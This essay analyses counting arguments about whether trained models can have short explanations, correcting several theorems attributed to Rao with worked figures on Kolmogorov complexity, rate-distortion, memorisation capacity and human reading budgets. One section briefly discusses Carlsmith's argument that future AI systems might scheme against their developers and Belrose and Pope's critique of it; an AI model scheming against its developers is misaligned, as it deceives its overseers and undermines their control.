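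The figures are close to the truth. For an error of 25%, using V itself instead of its approximation raises the minimum from 193 to about 198 bits, while the bound from Delsarte and Piret guarantees a covering with about 2^207 members. Linear codes are more orderly lists, in which adding two tables row by row (writing 0 for 1 + 1) gives another table on the list, so a few tables generate all the others. Potukuchi and Zhang (2019), in *Improved efficiency for covering codes matching the sphere-covering bound*, cite an earlier theorem that almost all random linear codes come close to the bound. They also construct a code without randomness, whose error exceeds δ by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/log N. Since N is 2^n, that is roughly 1/n, so the excess shrinks slowly as inputs are added.

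These coverings, like the catalogue of coin-toss tables, don't help anyone understand a model. But their members belong to I_k because they have short enough programs, so an impossibility claim about description length has to hold for them too.

### Rao's theorem on random functions

Rao's Theorem 2.21 is about a yes/no function of n inputs, chosen by tossing a coin for each row of its truth table. It states that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), every explanation of up to 2^n − n bits, less a constant, is wrong on at least a quarter of the rows. For ten inputs, this would apply to explanations of up to almost 1,014 bits, although the whole truth table takes only 1,024. The table above gives 193 bits for the same error rate.

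The proof starts correctly. It fixes one explanation g before the coin tosses, so f agrees with g on N/2 inputs on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, the chance of at least N/2 + t agreements is at most e^(−2t²/N). For agreement on at least three quarters of the inputs, t = N/4, so the chance is at most e^(−N/8), or about 2^(−0.18N).

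There are up to 2^(k+1) − 1 candidates for g, and one of them may do well by luck. The union bound deals with this by adding up the chances. The probability that any explanation in I_k agrees with f on three quarters of inputs is less than

2^(k+1) × 2^(−0.18N).

This is small as long as k stays well below 0.18N. Rao substitutes k = N − n and claims that the second factor still dominates. But with ten inputs, the product is 2^1015 × 2^(−185) = 2^830. Every probability is at most 1, so this bound gives no information.

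Besides having a faulty proof, this theorem is false. The simplest counterexample is a truncated table, again with a 100-bit header, that gives zero for every missing row. With twenty inputs, a budget of N − 20 bits has room for all but 120 of the 1,048,576 rows, so the error is at most 0.012% for any f. Adjusting the theorem's unspecified constant doesn't help, because reducing the budget by a fixed number of bits only adds that many missing rows.

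Copying slightly more than half the table and guessing the rest, as in the 17-bit method, brings the error below a quarter with a budget of little more than N/2. Coverings extend the refutation down to about 0.21N. For an error of 24%, H(δ) is 0.795, and the following program gives any function f an explanation:

1. Calculate N from the number of inputs, and from N the size M of a list that the coin-toss argument guarantees to exist.
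2. Go through all lists of M truth tables in alphabetical order, and stop at the first that covers every function with an error of at most 24%.
3. Take the entry whose number is written in the program, and look up the answer for the given input.

The instructions have a fixed length. Only the entry number depends on f, and it takes about 0.205N + 1.5n bits, so the whole program is shorter than 0.21N bits when N is large. In their proofs, Vereshchagin and Vitányi also find a covering by search and then name one of its members. The search is infeasible even for quite small n, but K does not depend on running time. Therefore, for large n and any budget between 0.21N and N − n, every function has an explanation with an error below a quarter, and the event that Rao gives a probability of nearly 1 never happens.

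The correct theorem replaces N − n with the range in which the union bound works. Using V instead of Hoeffding's inequality makes that range slightly larger. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), every explanation errs on more than a share δ of inputs as long as

k ≤ (1 − H(δ))N − n − 1.

For ten inputs and an error of a quarter, the limit is 182 bits instead of nearly 1,014. For twenty inputs and the same error, it is 197,868 bits, far more than anyone would put in an explanation for a human reader.

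Rao's qualitative conclusion about random functions therefore still holds, but for short explanations a lower bound of 25% on the error is much too low. With twenty inputs and at most 300 bits of explanation, the corrected inequality shows that the error is at least 48.9% for almost every function. The better of "always yes" and "always no" already has an error of 50% or less, so a 300-bit explanation barely improves on a constant answer.

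### Rate and distortion

The formula (1 − H(δ))N comes from rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded to study messages that a sender has too few bits to transmit exactly. The rate is the number of bits available, and the distortion measures the loss. In sound compression, for example, a good distortion measure hardly penalises the removal of frequencies that nobody can hear. We can likewise treat a truth table as the message and an explanation as its compressed version.

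Shannon proved that, when long messages from a random source may be reproduced with average distortion up to δ, the lowest possible rate per symbol is the least information the reproduced symbol can carry about the original within that limit. If each row is a fair coin toss, it starts with one bit of uncertainty. Someone who sees the explanation's answer, which is wrong with probability δ, still has H(δ) bits of uncertainty, so the explanation must have supplied the other 1 − H(δ) bits.

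Other sources need fewer bits. If each row is a yes with probability 10%, independently of the rest, the rate is H(0.1) − H(δ) for errors up to 10%. For 1,024 rows and an error of 1%, this comes to about 398 bits, compared with 941 for coin-toss tables. At an error of 10% it is zero, because always answering "no" is wrong on 10% of rows on average. The figures for coin-toss tables are therefore no guide to a model drawn from a different source, let alone one trained on data.

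Shannon's theorem also concerns averages, while anyone who wants to explain a model has one function to deal with. Vereshchagin and Vitányi supply a version for individual objects. For a string x and a distortion δ, they take the lowest Kolmogorov complexity of any string within δ of x. If x is the truth table of f, this is the quantity that Rao calls the explanation complexity κ_f(δ), the length of the shortest program for any g with error at most δ. Apart from terms of order log N, their results give

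K(f) − H(δ)N ≤ κ_f(δ) ≤ (1 − H(δ))N.

The upper limit comes from coverings. The lower limit holds because adding a list of the rows to correct turns a program for g into a program for f. That list takes at most about H(δ)N bits, so g's program cannot be shorter than K(f) by much more than that.

An argument about a particular model needs the lower limit, which weakens quickly as the allowed error grows. Suppose K(f) is N/2, half the length of the truth table, or about 500,000 bits for twenty binary inputs. Since H(0.11) is about 0.5, the lower limit reaches zero at an error of 11%. It then no longer rules out a very short explanation, and some functions have one. For example, a function that outputs "no" except on a randomly chosen 11% of inputs has K(f) of about N/2, but "always no" explains it with an error of 11%.

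Between the two limits, κ_f can fall in almost any pattern. One of Vereshchagin and Vitányi's examples is a string whose curve stays almost flat while the permitted error rises from 1/6 to 1/3. For a truth table with twenty inputs, their formulas give about 767,000 bits for an exact copy and about 86,000 for an error of either 1/6 or 1/3, with deviations that are small relative to N when N is large. A slight increase in the budget around 86,000 bits therefore halves the error. Rao suggests that extra length brings diminishing returns, and cites a theorem about smooth functions that holds for all budgets above some threshold. That threshold can be K(f), since the error is zero from there on. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how returns behave at shorter budgets, where people would want to know them.

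When Vereshchagin and Vitányi average these individual curves over a well-behaved random source, they approximately recover Shannon's curve. They also prove that the shortest approximation at a given distortion leaves errors with about as little pattern as any other could leave. This suggests that approximation could remove noise as well as save space. De Rooij and Vitányi tested this in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, using standard compression techniques in place of K. In one experiment, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe, the input was a picture of a cross with artificial noise. An exact copy of the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits. The best approximation at about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three pixels, and further bits mostly reproduced noise.

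An explanation of a model could likewise be a short rule that leaves out scattered exceptions. But a compressor gives only an upper bound on K, so a short rule may exist even when the compressed file is long. De Rooij and Vitányi also note that good approximations are hard to find and that their solutions are slow.

### Smooth functions

Many models return a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. For these, let the error δ be the largest gap between the outputs of f and g on any input. There are infinitely many such functions, so we have to restrict them before we can start counting. Rao assumes that f has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and is L-Lipschitz, meaning the outputs for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. With L = 1, moving an input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1.

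Theorem 3.4 states that for any such f, every explanation of k bits or fewer has an error of at least some constant times L × 2^(−k/d). The function that always returns 0 is a counterexample, because it is L-Lipschitz for every L and the short program "return 0" explains it with no error. Requiring f to be as steep as L allows doesn't fix the theorem. With L = 1, the function that returns its first input is that steep, and it has an equally trivial program.

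The mistake is in the first step of the proof. Rao argues that a function g with K(g) at most k can divide the input space into at most 2^(k+1) regions with different constant values, because I_k has at most that many members. But this bound limits the number of functions, and one function can take any number of values. The expression round(x[0],100), which rounds the first input to 100 decimal places, has 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits each. It takes 10^100 + 1 values, far more than the 2^121 (about 3 × 10^36) that Rao's argument would allow.

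A later step reverses an inequality. Under the Lipschitz condition, f varies by at most L times the diameter of a region. Rao concludes that f can vary by at least that much and that g must therefore miss this variation, but the actual f may not vary at all.

A correct lower bound has to apply to some function, not every function. Divide the input space into m^d equal cells, with m along each side. In each cell, build a bump whose height at any point is L times the distance to the nearest wall, so it is zero at the walls and L/(2m) high at the centre. Each bump can point up or down independently of the others. All 2^(m^d) choices give L-Lipschitz functions, because the slope is never steeper than L and the pieces meet at zero.

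Two of these functions that differ in any cell are L/m apart at its centre. An explanation g cannot be less than L/(2m) from both. If the error must be below δ = L/(2m), each of the 2^(m^d) functions therefore needs an explanation of its own, and by the counting bound at least one of them needs

m^d = (L/2δ)^d

bits. In fact most of them need nearly that many, since fewer than 1 in 512 can have an explanation 10 bits shorter. For ten inputs, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, there are ten cells along each side and the bound is 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. At an error of exactly 0.05, "always 0" would be good enough for all these functions. Nine cells along each side rule that out as well, and the bound is still about 3.5 billion bits.

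This also gives the lower bound on the error that should have been in Theorem 3.4. If descriptions are limited to k bits, let m be the smallest number of cells per side for which m^d exceeds k. Some function then has an error of at least L/(2m), which is roughly L / (2k^(1/d)) when k is large. With ten inputs, L = 1 and k = 300, m is 2 because 2^10 exceeds 300, so the bound is 0.25. Rao's expression gives 2^(−30), about a billionth, apart from its unspecified constant. As a lower bound, it is false for simple functions and far too low for the hardest ones.

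#### How many bits are enough

Rao's Theorem 3.2 gives an upper bound. Its proof also divides the space into cells, and g returns the value of f at the centre of the cell containing the input. No point in a cell is more than √d/(2m) from the centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). Storing each value takes on the order of log(L/δ) bits, and the total is O((L/δ)^d log(L/δ)) bits.

This is correct for a fixed number of inputs if the outputs lie in a known range. Without a known range, f could be a constant function whose value is a whole number with a million random digits, and no choice of L or δ would shorten the description of that number. The O also leaves out a factor that grows with d. In the example with ten inputs, the method needs 32 cells along each side, or about 10^15 in all, while the lower bound is 10^10 bits.

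Rao infers from Theorem 3.2 that explanation complexity grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, which also holds for functions that need only a few bits. The bumps show exponential growth only for the worst functions in the class.

Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov had settled the order of growth in 1959. They studied the base-2 logarithm of the size of the smallest covering, which they called ε-entropy and mathematicians now usually call metric entropy. For L-Lipschitz functions with outputs in a fixed range, it grows as a constant multiple of (L/δ)^d, where the constant depends on d. The logarithmic factor in Rao's bound is unnecessary because neighbouring cells have similar values, so an explanation can record the change from one cell to the next instead of each full value.

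For functions of a single input, we can draw the covering. Suppose that f(0) = 0, L = 1 and δ = 0.05. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into twenty equal steps and draw zigzags that start at 0 and rise or fall by 0.05 over each step. There are 2^20 such zigzags, and every function that meets these conditions stays within 0.05 of at least one of them. To find that zigzag, we make it rise over a step if f at the end of the step is above the zigzag's height at the start, and fall otherwise. Twenty bits are therefore enough to name an explanation for any of these functions, while some functions of ten inputs need billions. With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of bits by about a thousand.

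All of these figures depend on measuring error by the largest gap. The bumps are high only near the centres of their cells, and with ten inputs their average height is one eleventh of their peak. For the functions that seemed to need 10^10 bits, the explanation "always 0" is wrong by 0.05 at worst but by less than 0.005 on average. A regulator who cares about average error could accept that explanation for all of these functions.

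### Errors to look for

These tests catch most of the mistakes above, and they apply to any argument that combines a count with a permitted error.

- Try the claim on a constant function. If it is supposed to hold for every f and fails here, the count probably supports it only for some f, or for almost every f.
- Put numbers into the union bound. If the number of candidates times the chance of success for each exceeds 1, the bound proves nothing.
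- Compare the claimed budget with (1 − H(δ))N. Above that figure, apart from terms of order log N, every yes/no function has an explanation with error δ.
- If the argument starts from a large K(f), subtract H(δ)N before applying it to approximations.
- Check that the number of functions in I_k has not turned into a limit on the values or regions of a single function.
- See whether a claim that explanations must be long rests on an upper bound, often written with a capital O.
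- Find out whether δ is a share of inputs, an average gap or a largest gap, and whether it stays the same throughout the proof.

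## Apply the count to one trained model

Counting shows that a function whose truth table comes from coin tosses almost certainly has no short explanation. A bank's credit model comes from a training run, so ruling out a short explanation for it requires showing that this particular function f is complex, meaning that K(f) exceeds the budget k. If the explanation may be wrong on a share δ of inputs, K(f) must exceed k by more than about H(δ)N bits.

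### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao's Theorem 2.17, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is about a single model f. Suppose an explanation g has K(g) < K(f) − c, where the constant c depends only on the universal machine. Rao proves that f and g then differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

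This proof uses neither the constant c nor the counting bound. It works for any quantity that depends only on the function. For example, two functions with different numbers of yes rows must differ on at least one row. The theorem holds for every f, but it is useful only to someone who already knows that K(f) exceeds the budget. If K(f) is within the budget, f belongs to I_k and is its own perfect explanation.

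The theorem also guarantees only that a shorter description will be wrong on at least one input. Suppose we compute parity on black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, but reverse the answer for one picture chosen at random. The new function needs a program of close to 784 bits, because anyone who had the program could identify the chosen picture by comparing the function with parity on every picture. Parity itself has a much shorter program and differs from the new function on only one picture in about 10^236.

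A larger gap guarantees more disagreements, but still very few. The list of corrections that turns g into f must be roughly as long as the gap, and each entry takes at most 784 bits. A gap of a billion bits therefore guarantees only about 1.3 million wrong pictures out of 10^236, and an auditor testing pictures at random would almost certainly never find one of them.

Theorem 2.18 derives a minimum error from this disagreement. If the budget is below K(f) − c, the error is at least the smallest distance between a correct output of f and any other output. The proof measures error by the largest gap on any input, so for a yes/no model the error is 1 whether one row is wrong or all of them are. Measured as the share of rows that are wrong, one wrong row in a twenty-input table is an error of about one in a million. For a model that returns a probability, the bound depends on the number format,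 and it is 0.01 if the model rounds to two decimal places. Among 32-bit floating-point numbers, a value just above one half has a neighbour about 0.00000006 away, and smaller values have closer neighbours. There is no smallest distance between real numbers, so for them the bound is zero.

In a supporting lemma, Rao makes the stronger claim that any explanation with fewer than K(f) bits has a positive error, even when the error is averaged over the inputs that occur in practice. This is false. A model could compute parity on every input that ever occurs and give answers chosen by coin toss on a million inputs that never do. K(f) would be around a million bits, but parity would explain the model with an average error of zero. In the proof, Rao replaces f with a different function that is simpler on the unused inputs, then treats its lower complexity as a contradiction.

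### Upper bounds from the weights and the training recipe

Any network that runs on a computer has a finite K(f), because its weights and the software that runs them make up a program for f. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a language model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk. This model is a function if we fix the arithmetic and have it return probabilities instead of picking words at random. Its K(f) is then at most 256 billion bits plus the length of the software.

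Lossless compression can lower this bound, as long as the program includes the decompressor. Part of the file is redundant, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, apart from rounding. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! possible orders, so recording one of them wastes about 43,250 bits.

Rounding each weight from 32 bits to 4 would shrink the file to 4 gigabytes, but the rounded network usually computes a slightly different function. The size of its file is therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest approximate explanation of f, and K(f) itself may be larger.

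A third kind of program contains the training code, the data and the random seed instead of the trained weights, and it trains the network from scratch before it answers. K measures only the program's length, so months of computation don't increase it. If training is deterministic, K(f) is at most the length of this program plus a constant. For the model with 8 billion parameters, this bound is no improvement, because Morris and colleagues put the model's training text at about 7 terabytes, some 220 times the size of the weight file.

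The result is very different for a network that learns a game only by playing itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess, shogi and Go. The recipe needs no data file because the program generates the games from the rules. Suppose a network has 20 million weights of 32 bits each, or 640 million bits, while the rules, code and seed fit into 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. The recipe is then 800 times shorter than the weights. Making the network a thousand times larger would change only a few numbers in the code, so the bound on K(f) would stay almost the same.

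This bound requires the program to reproduce the training run exactly. Parallel chips may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting rounding differences can change the final weights, so the program has to specify the order or record its effects. It also has to contain any random bits that training drew from a physical source, but it can regenerate pseudo-random bits from a short seed.

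### Chaitin's limit on proofs

A sceptic needs a lower bound on K(f), but Gregory Chaitin showed that there is a limit to how high a bound anyone can prove. If a formal system with fixed axioms and rules, such as standard set theory, proves only true statements, then there is a number L for which it cannot prove "K(f) > L" for any specific function f.

The proof uses a program that does the following:

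1. List all proofs in the system, from the shortest upwards.
2. Stop at the first one that proves "K(f) > L" for some specific f, which the statement identifies by its truth table or by a program.
3. Compute that f on the given input.

Suppose the axioms, the proof checker and the search instructions take 10,000 bits, and L is 10,100. Writing L in binary takes 14 bits, or 30 if we double each bit and add an end mark, so the whole program has 10,030 bits. If the search succeeded, this program would compute f, but the system would have proved that no program of 10,100 bits or fewer does. The system therefore contains no such proof. The same argument rules out proofs for larger values of L, because writing L takes only about twice its logarithm in bits.

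With such a system, nobody could prove that the 32-gigabyte model's K(f) is at least 11,000 bits, although the true value may well be far higher. A budget of 300 bits is below this limit, so Chaitin's theorem does not rule out a proof that K(f) exceeds 300. But proving this directly would require eliminating up to 2^301 − 1 programs, including those that run forever.

A more restricted language makes proof practical. There are about 1.4 × 10^14 decision trees with seven splits on twenty yes/no features. A computer that checked a billion trees a second would check them all in about 39 hours. If none matched the bank's model exactly, this would prove that the model has no exact explanation of that form. A scoring rule or a short formula might still match it exactly.

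### Circuit lower bounds in late 2026

Circuit size is also computable in principle, by trying every circuit in order of size. Lower bounds have still been very hard to prove. Shannon's count shows that almost every function needs a very large circuit, but it does not identify any such function. In February 2026, *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* described finding specific functions with high circuit complexity as a major open problem.

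Gate elimination was the most successful method for unrestricted circuits. A mathematician fixes one input at 0 or 1, shows that some gates become unnecessary, and repeats the process. If every step removes at least three gates, the original circuit, with n inputs, had at least about 3n gates. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) recounts the history of these bounds. Larry Stockmeyer and Wolfgang Paul obtained bounds of about 2.5n, and Norbert Blum reached 3n. Nobody exceeded Blum's coefficient for more than thirty years, and Li and Yang later raised it to 3.1.

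In October, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) credited Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of about 3.5n gates. By November, Yianni and Allahyar were citing 4n from the same pair. With twenty inputs, 4n is 80 gates, while a typical function needs about 52,000. Yianni and Allahyar's own result is for 3-SAT, the problem of whether a formula made of three-part clauses has a solution. For one way of encoding such formulas in bits, they raised the lower bound from n − 1 to about 2.43n gates and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

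An OpenAI model broke the linear barrier that same month. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the model proved, in a paper on matrix multiplication, that a circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, to check whether a list contains a repeated entry. OpenAI had not announced this result. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Williams said that research on such problems had been stuck since the early 1970s.

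A still larger advance concerns arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of the 1979 conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with Lean versions. The result implies that circuits for the permanent, a close relative of the determinant, must grow faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows in the matrix. It does not settle P versus NP.

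These results give no lower bound on K(f). "Compare every pair of entries and report any match" is nearly a complete program for finding repeats, however many gates the task requires. Any function defined in a paragraph has a small K(f), provided a programmer can turn the definition into code. A function with a K(f) of a billion bits has no such definition, because specifying it takes about a billion bits.

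### Memorised coin tosses

There is another way to get a lower bound for one trained network, which replaces proof with near certainty. Toss a coin m times, train the network on the results x, and measure how well it has memorised them. If the network assigns probability p(x) to the whole data set, a method called arithmetic coding can store x in about log2(1/p(x)) bits for anyone who has the network. A program for f together with this compressed record is a description of x, so

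K(x) ≤ K(f) + log2(1/p(x)) + c,

where c covers the decoder and the marks that separate the parts. Fewer than 1 in 512 strings of m bits have a description at least 10 bits shorter than themselves. With a probability above 99.8%, therefore,

K(f) > m − log2(1/p(x)) − 10 − c.

K(f) is therefore at least the number of bits that the network saves in storing its training data, minus a small overhead.

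Morris and colleagues measured this saving. They trained GPT-style networks on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly and independently, so there was no pattern to learn. They enlarged the data set until the saving stopped growing, and took the maximum saving as the network's capacity. They tried 16 combinations of depth and width, from about 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters. The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added very little. Individual results ranged from 2.86 to 4.23, and their summary figure is about 3.6.

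The largest of these networks stored 25.1 million bits in 16-bit weights that take up about 110 million bits. If the data were truly random, K(f) is therefore between roughly 25 million and 110 million bits, apart from small overheads. The same inequality, with g in place of f, shows that a 300-bit explanation can save only about 300 bits on the same data, so it would miss almost everything the network memorised. This is an impossibility result about a particular trained network, though one that has learned only noise. "It has memorised a random list" would probably satisfy anyone who asked what the network does, but it is not an explanation under Rao's definitions.

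The lower bound holds only if the training data is truly random, which requires coin tosses or some other physical source. Computers usually generate random training data from a short seed. The code and the seed then describe the network, so K(f) is small however many bits the network stores.

Capacity also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels and another family of transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure of 3.6 with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which they obtained using synthetic facts.

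At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter it could hold about 17.5 gigabytes, and at 0.78 about 7 gigabytes. These are extrapolations to a model ten thousand times larger than any of the 16 networks. They also measure only how much a model could store, so they give no lower bound for a model trained on ordinary text. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger data sets, this memorisation declined and the networks began to learn reusable patterns.

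### Measuring learned structure

A measure of those patterns has to separate them from noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Finzi and colleagues, proposes epiplexity, the amount of structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A list of coin tosses contains a lot of information in the ordinary sense but almost no epiplexity, because it has no structure.

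Self-play was one of the puzzles behind this definition. A deterministic process appears to add no information to its input, yet a network can learn to play well from games that a short program generates. An observer with unlimited time could work out the finished network from the rules and the code, but an observer with limited time cannot, so it has something to learn from the games. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, adds that if the learner receives a simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulator's output given that code can collapse.

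Another approach uses a two-part code, which describes a model and then uses it to describe the data. In classical statistics, describing a model with d parameters fitted to m observations takes about (d/2) log2 m bits, because more observations justify more precise parameters. For a million parameters and a million observations, this is about 10 million bits. Neural networks need less precision, since many settings of the weights fit the data almost equally well.

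*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that such networks have a two-part code whose extra length, for large data sets, depends on the local learning coefficient. The coefficient measures how fast the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the required fit becomes stricter. In singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that the paper draws on, it replaces d/2 and can be far smaller. If it were 10,000 in the example, the model part would take about 200,000 bits instead of 10 million.

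Neither measure is a lower bound on K(f), because a network that learned by self-play could score highly on both and still have a recipe of under a million bits.

### Does a trained network resemble a random function?

After the theorem on random functions, Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave like random functions in certain regions of their input space. The model can't do so over its whole input space, because its weight file is too small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A typical function that answers each prompt with yes or no has a K(f) of about 10^470 bits, whereas the K(f) of the 8-billion-parameter model is at most 256 billion bits plus the size of its software.

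The file's size also limits how many prompts can have random answers. If the network's yes/no answers on the first M prompts in alphabetical order were as patternless as coin tosses, K(f) would be at least about M bits, so M could not be much above 256 billion. A network could seem random on far more prompts by computing something like a cipher, but a cipher has a short program, so the theorem on random functions would not apply to it.

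Even among the functions that a network can compute, some are far more likely than others when the weights are set at random. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this on a small network with seven binary inputs in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They set the weights at random ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Some functions appeared repeatedly, and the most frequent ones were simple according to a standard compression method. There are 2^128 yes/no functions of seven binary inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so if all were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been about 1 in 7 × 10^18.

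A universal machine with prefix-free programs shows a similar bias if we feed it coin tosses. If "always no" has a 50-bit program, the machine produces it with probability at least 2^(−50), compared with 2^(−1,048,576) for a uniform draw from the functions of twenty inputs. In a network, a simple function often leaves many weights free to vary, so a large share of possible settings compute it.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this bias helps explain how trained networks behave. They varied the initial bias by changing the distribution of the random weights, then used the bias and each function's fit to the data to predict which functions training would find. The predictions agreed closely with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method. The researchers also found that although the number of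 functions grows exponentially with complexity, each function's probability falls fast enough to cancel this growth.

These experiments used small yes/no functions and stand-ins for K. The bias is only a tendency, as the networks that memorised random sequences show. "Simple" is also relative to the number of prompts a function accepts. A function that accepts 10^470 prompts is extraordinarily simple if its K(f) is a billion bits, even though nobody could read its program.

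#### The overfitting objection

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to uniform counting in general in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticized an argument in a report by Joe Carlsmith that future AI systems might scheme against their developers, partly because schemers could have so many different goals. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general pattern: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

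Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, networks should overfit severely, matching their training data but failing on new inputs. Suppose a network with twenty yes/no inputs has learned the right answers for 712 rows of the table. Among all functions that agree with those answers, fewer than one in 2^197,000 is right on at least three quarters of the remaining rows. If all these functions were equally likely, useful learning would be practically impossible, yet trained networks often do well on new data.

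One reply is that overfitting is rare today because engineers spent years finding methods to prevent it, and that nobody has found such methods for scheming yet. This may be a fair point about scheming, but for explanations it supports the objection, because those methods are part of why a trained model differs from a typical function. Another reply is to count weight settings or programs instead of functions. This gives simple functions more weight, so the count no longer predicts overfitting, but it also no longer implies that the model is complex. A looser version of the argument drops the uniform count and claims only that a large number of Xs is some reason to take them seriously. Applied to explanations, this version makes a complex model unsurprising but gives no figure for K(f).

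#### How much randomness the count requires

The count can work without a uniform draw. Suppose that training produces no single function with a probability above 2^(−h). Since I_k has fewer than 2^(k+1) members, the probability that the trained model is one of them is below

2^(k+1−h).

For k = 300 and h = 320, this is less than 1 in 524,288. Training can heavily favour simple functions and still satisfy the condition, as long as about 320 bits of randomness remain in the result. A truly random 320-bit seed would supply them if every seed led to a different function. That is plausible for a large network, because two functions are different if they differ on even one input. Almost every model trained this way would have no exact explanation of 300 bits or fewer.

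But the extra complexity may come entirely from the random seed. If every training run ends up within 1% of the same simple rule, that rule explains all the models with an error of at most 1%. To extend the argument to approximate explanations, someone would have to show that, for each explanation in I_k, training produces a model within error δ of it with probability at most 2^(−h).

The argument needs the probability that a training run lands within δ of a given explanation to be at most 1 in 2^320, and retraining cannot establish a bound that small. Suppose engineers train a thousand models with different seeds, and every two of them disagree on more than a fraction 2δ of inputs. Any given explanation can then be within δ of at most one of the thousand, which shows only that the probability is probably no higher than about 1 in 200.

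## Set a budget for a human reader

The examples so far have used 300 bits as a human reader's budget without justifying the number. An impossibility claim about people requires a justified figure and a reason to think that people can understand whatever fits the budget, because the counting bound also holds for programs that nobody can follow. Rao describes the threshold k as the "cognitive capacity" available for understanding a function and advises designers to divide it sensibly among the parts of an explanation, but the definition does not specify a value for k.

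### Bits on a page

One way to choose k is to estimate how many bits people read. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated the number of bits per character by having people guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time. In one trial the reader got 89 of 129 characters right on the first guess, and most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version the reader kept guessing until each character was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. An identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the passage from those numbers, which compress well because most of them are 1. Shannon concluded that a character of ordinary literary English carries about one bit for someone who has seen the preceding hundred characters, compared with 4.76 bits for a random letter or space.

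Later estimates are close to this. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give Shannon's bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and an upper estimate of 1.25 that Cover and King obtained in 1978 from people's bets. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) uses a language model instead of a human guesser and reports 2.56 nats per token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character if a token has three or four characters. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.77 bits per character for long prose from Project Gutenberg with digits and punctuation removed.

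At one bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters holds about 3,000 bits and a long novel about a million. The budget of 300 bits allows about 55 words. The table compares these figures with the sizes of two model files. Its fourth row assumes reading at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| 55 words of English | 300 |
| One page | 3,000 |
| A long novel | 1 million |
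| Forty years of full-time reading | 6.6 billion |
| Weights of a model with 8 billion parameters | 256 billion |
| A 10-terabyte model file | 80 trillion |

The model rows are file sizes, so they limit K(f) only from above, and a short training recipe can put it far lower.

There are about 2^14,265 ways to fill a page with letters and spaces, but only about 2^3,000 of them read like ordinary English. Programs of 3,000 bits can describe at most about that many functions. Shannon's readers were somewhat worse at predicting scientific writing, so a technical page carries more than 3,000 bits, but it would approach 14,000 only if its letters were nearly random.

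### How long would a full manual be?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably can't be much smaller than the network. For a 10-terabyte model, he would expect a manual of around 10 terabytes, the length of 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might make it 100 times shorter, and perhaps a system could write only the passages needed to answer someone's questions.

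This comparison gives each character of the novel a full byte, as a plain text file does. At one bit per character, 80 trillion bits would fill 80 million long novels, or 800,000 after the hundredfold reduction. But if we compress the novel, we should compress the model too. With 16-bit weights, the file holds 5 trillion parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured for memorised random data, these could store 18 trillion bits, or 18 million novels. The two corrections nearly cancel, so Greenblatt's figure is still a rough estimate of what such a file could hold. Reading 18 million novels would take about 2,700 people their whole working lives. We can't determine by counting whether a particular model uses that capacity, and so whether its manual would have to be this long.

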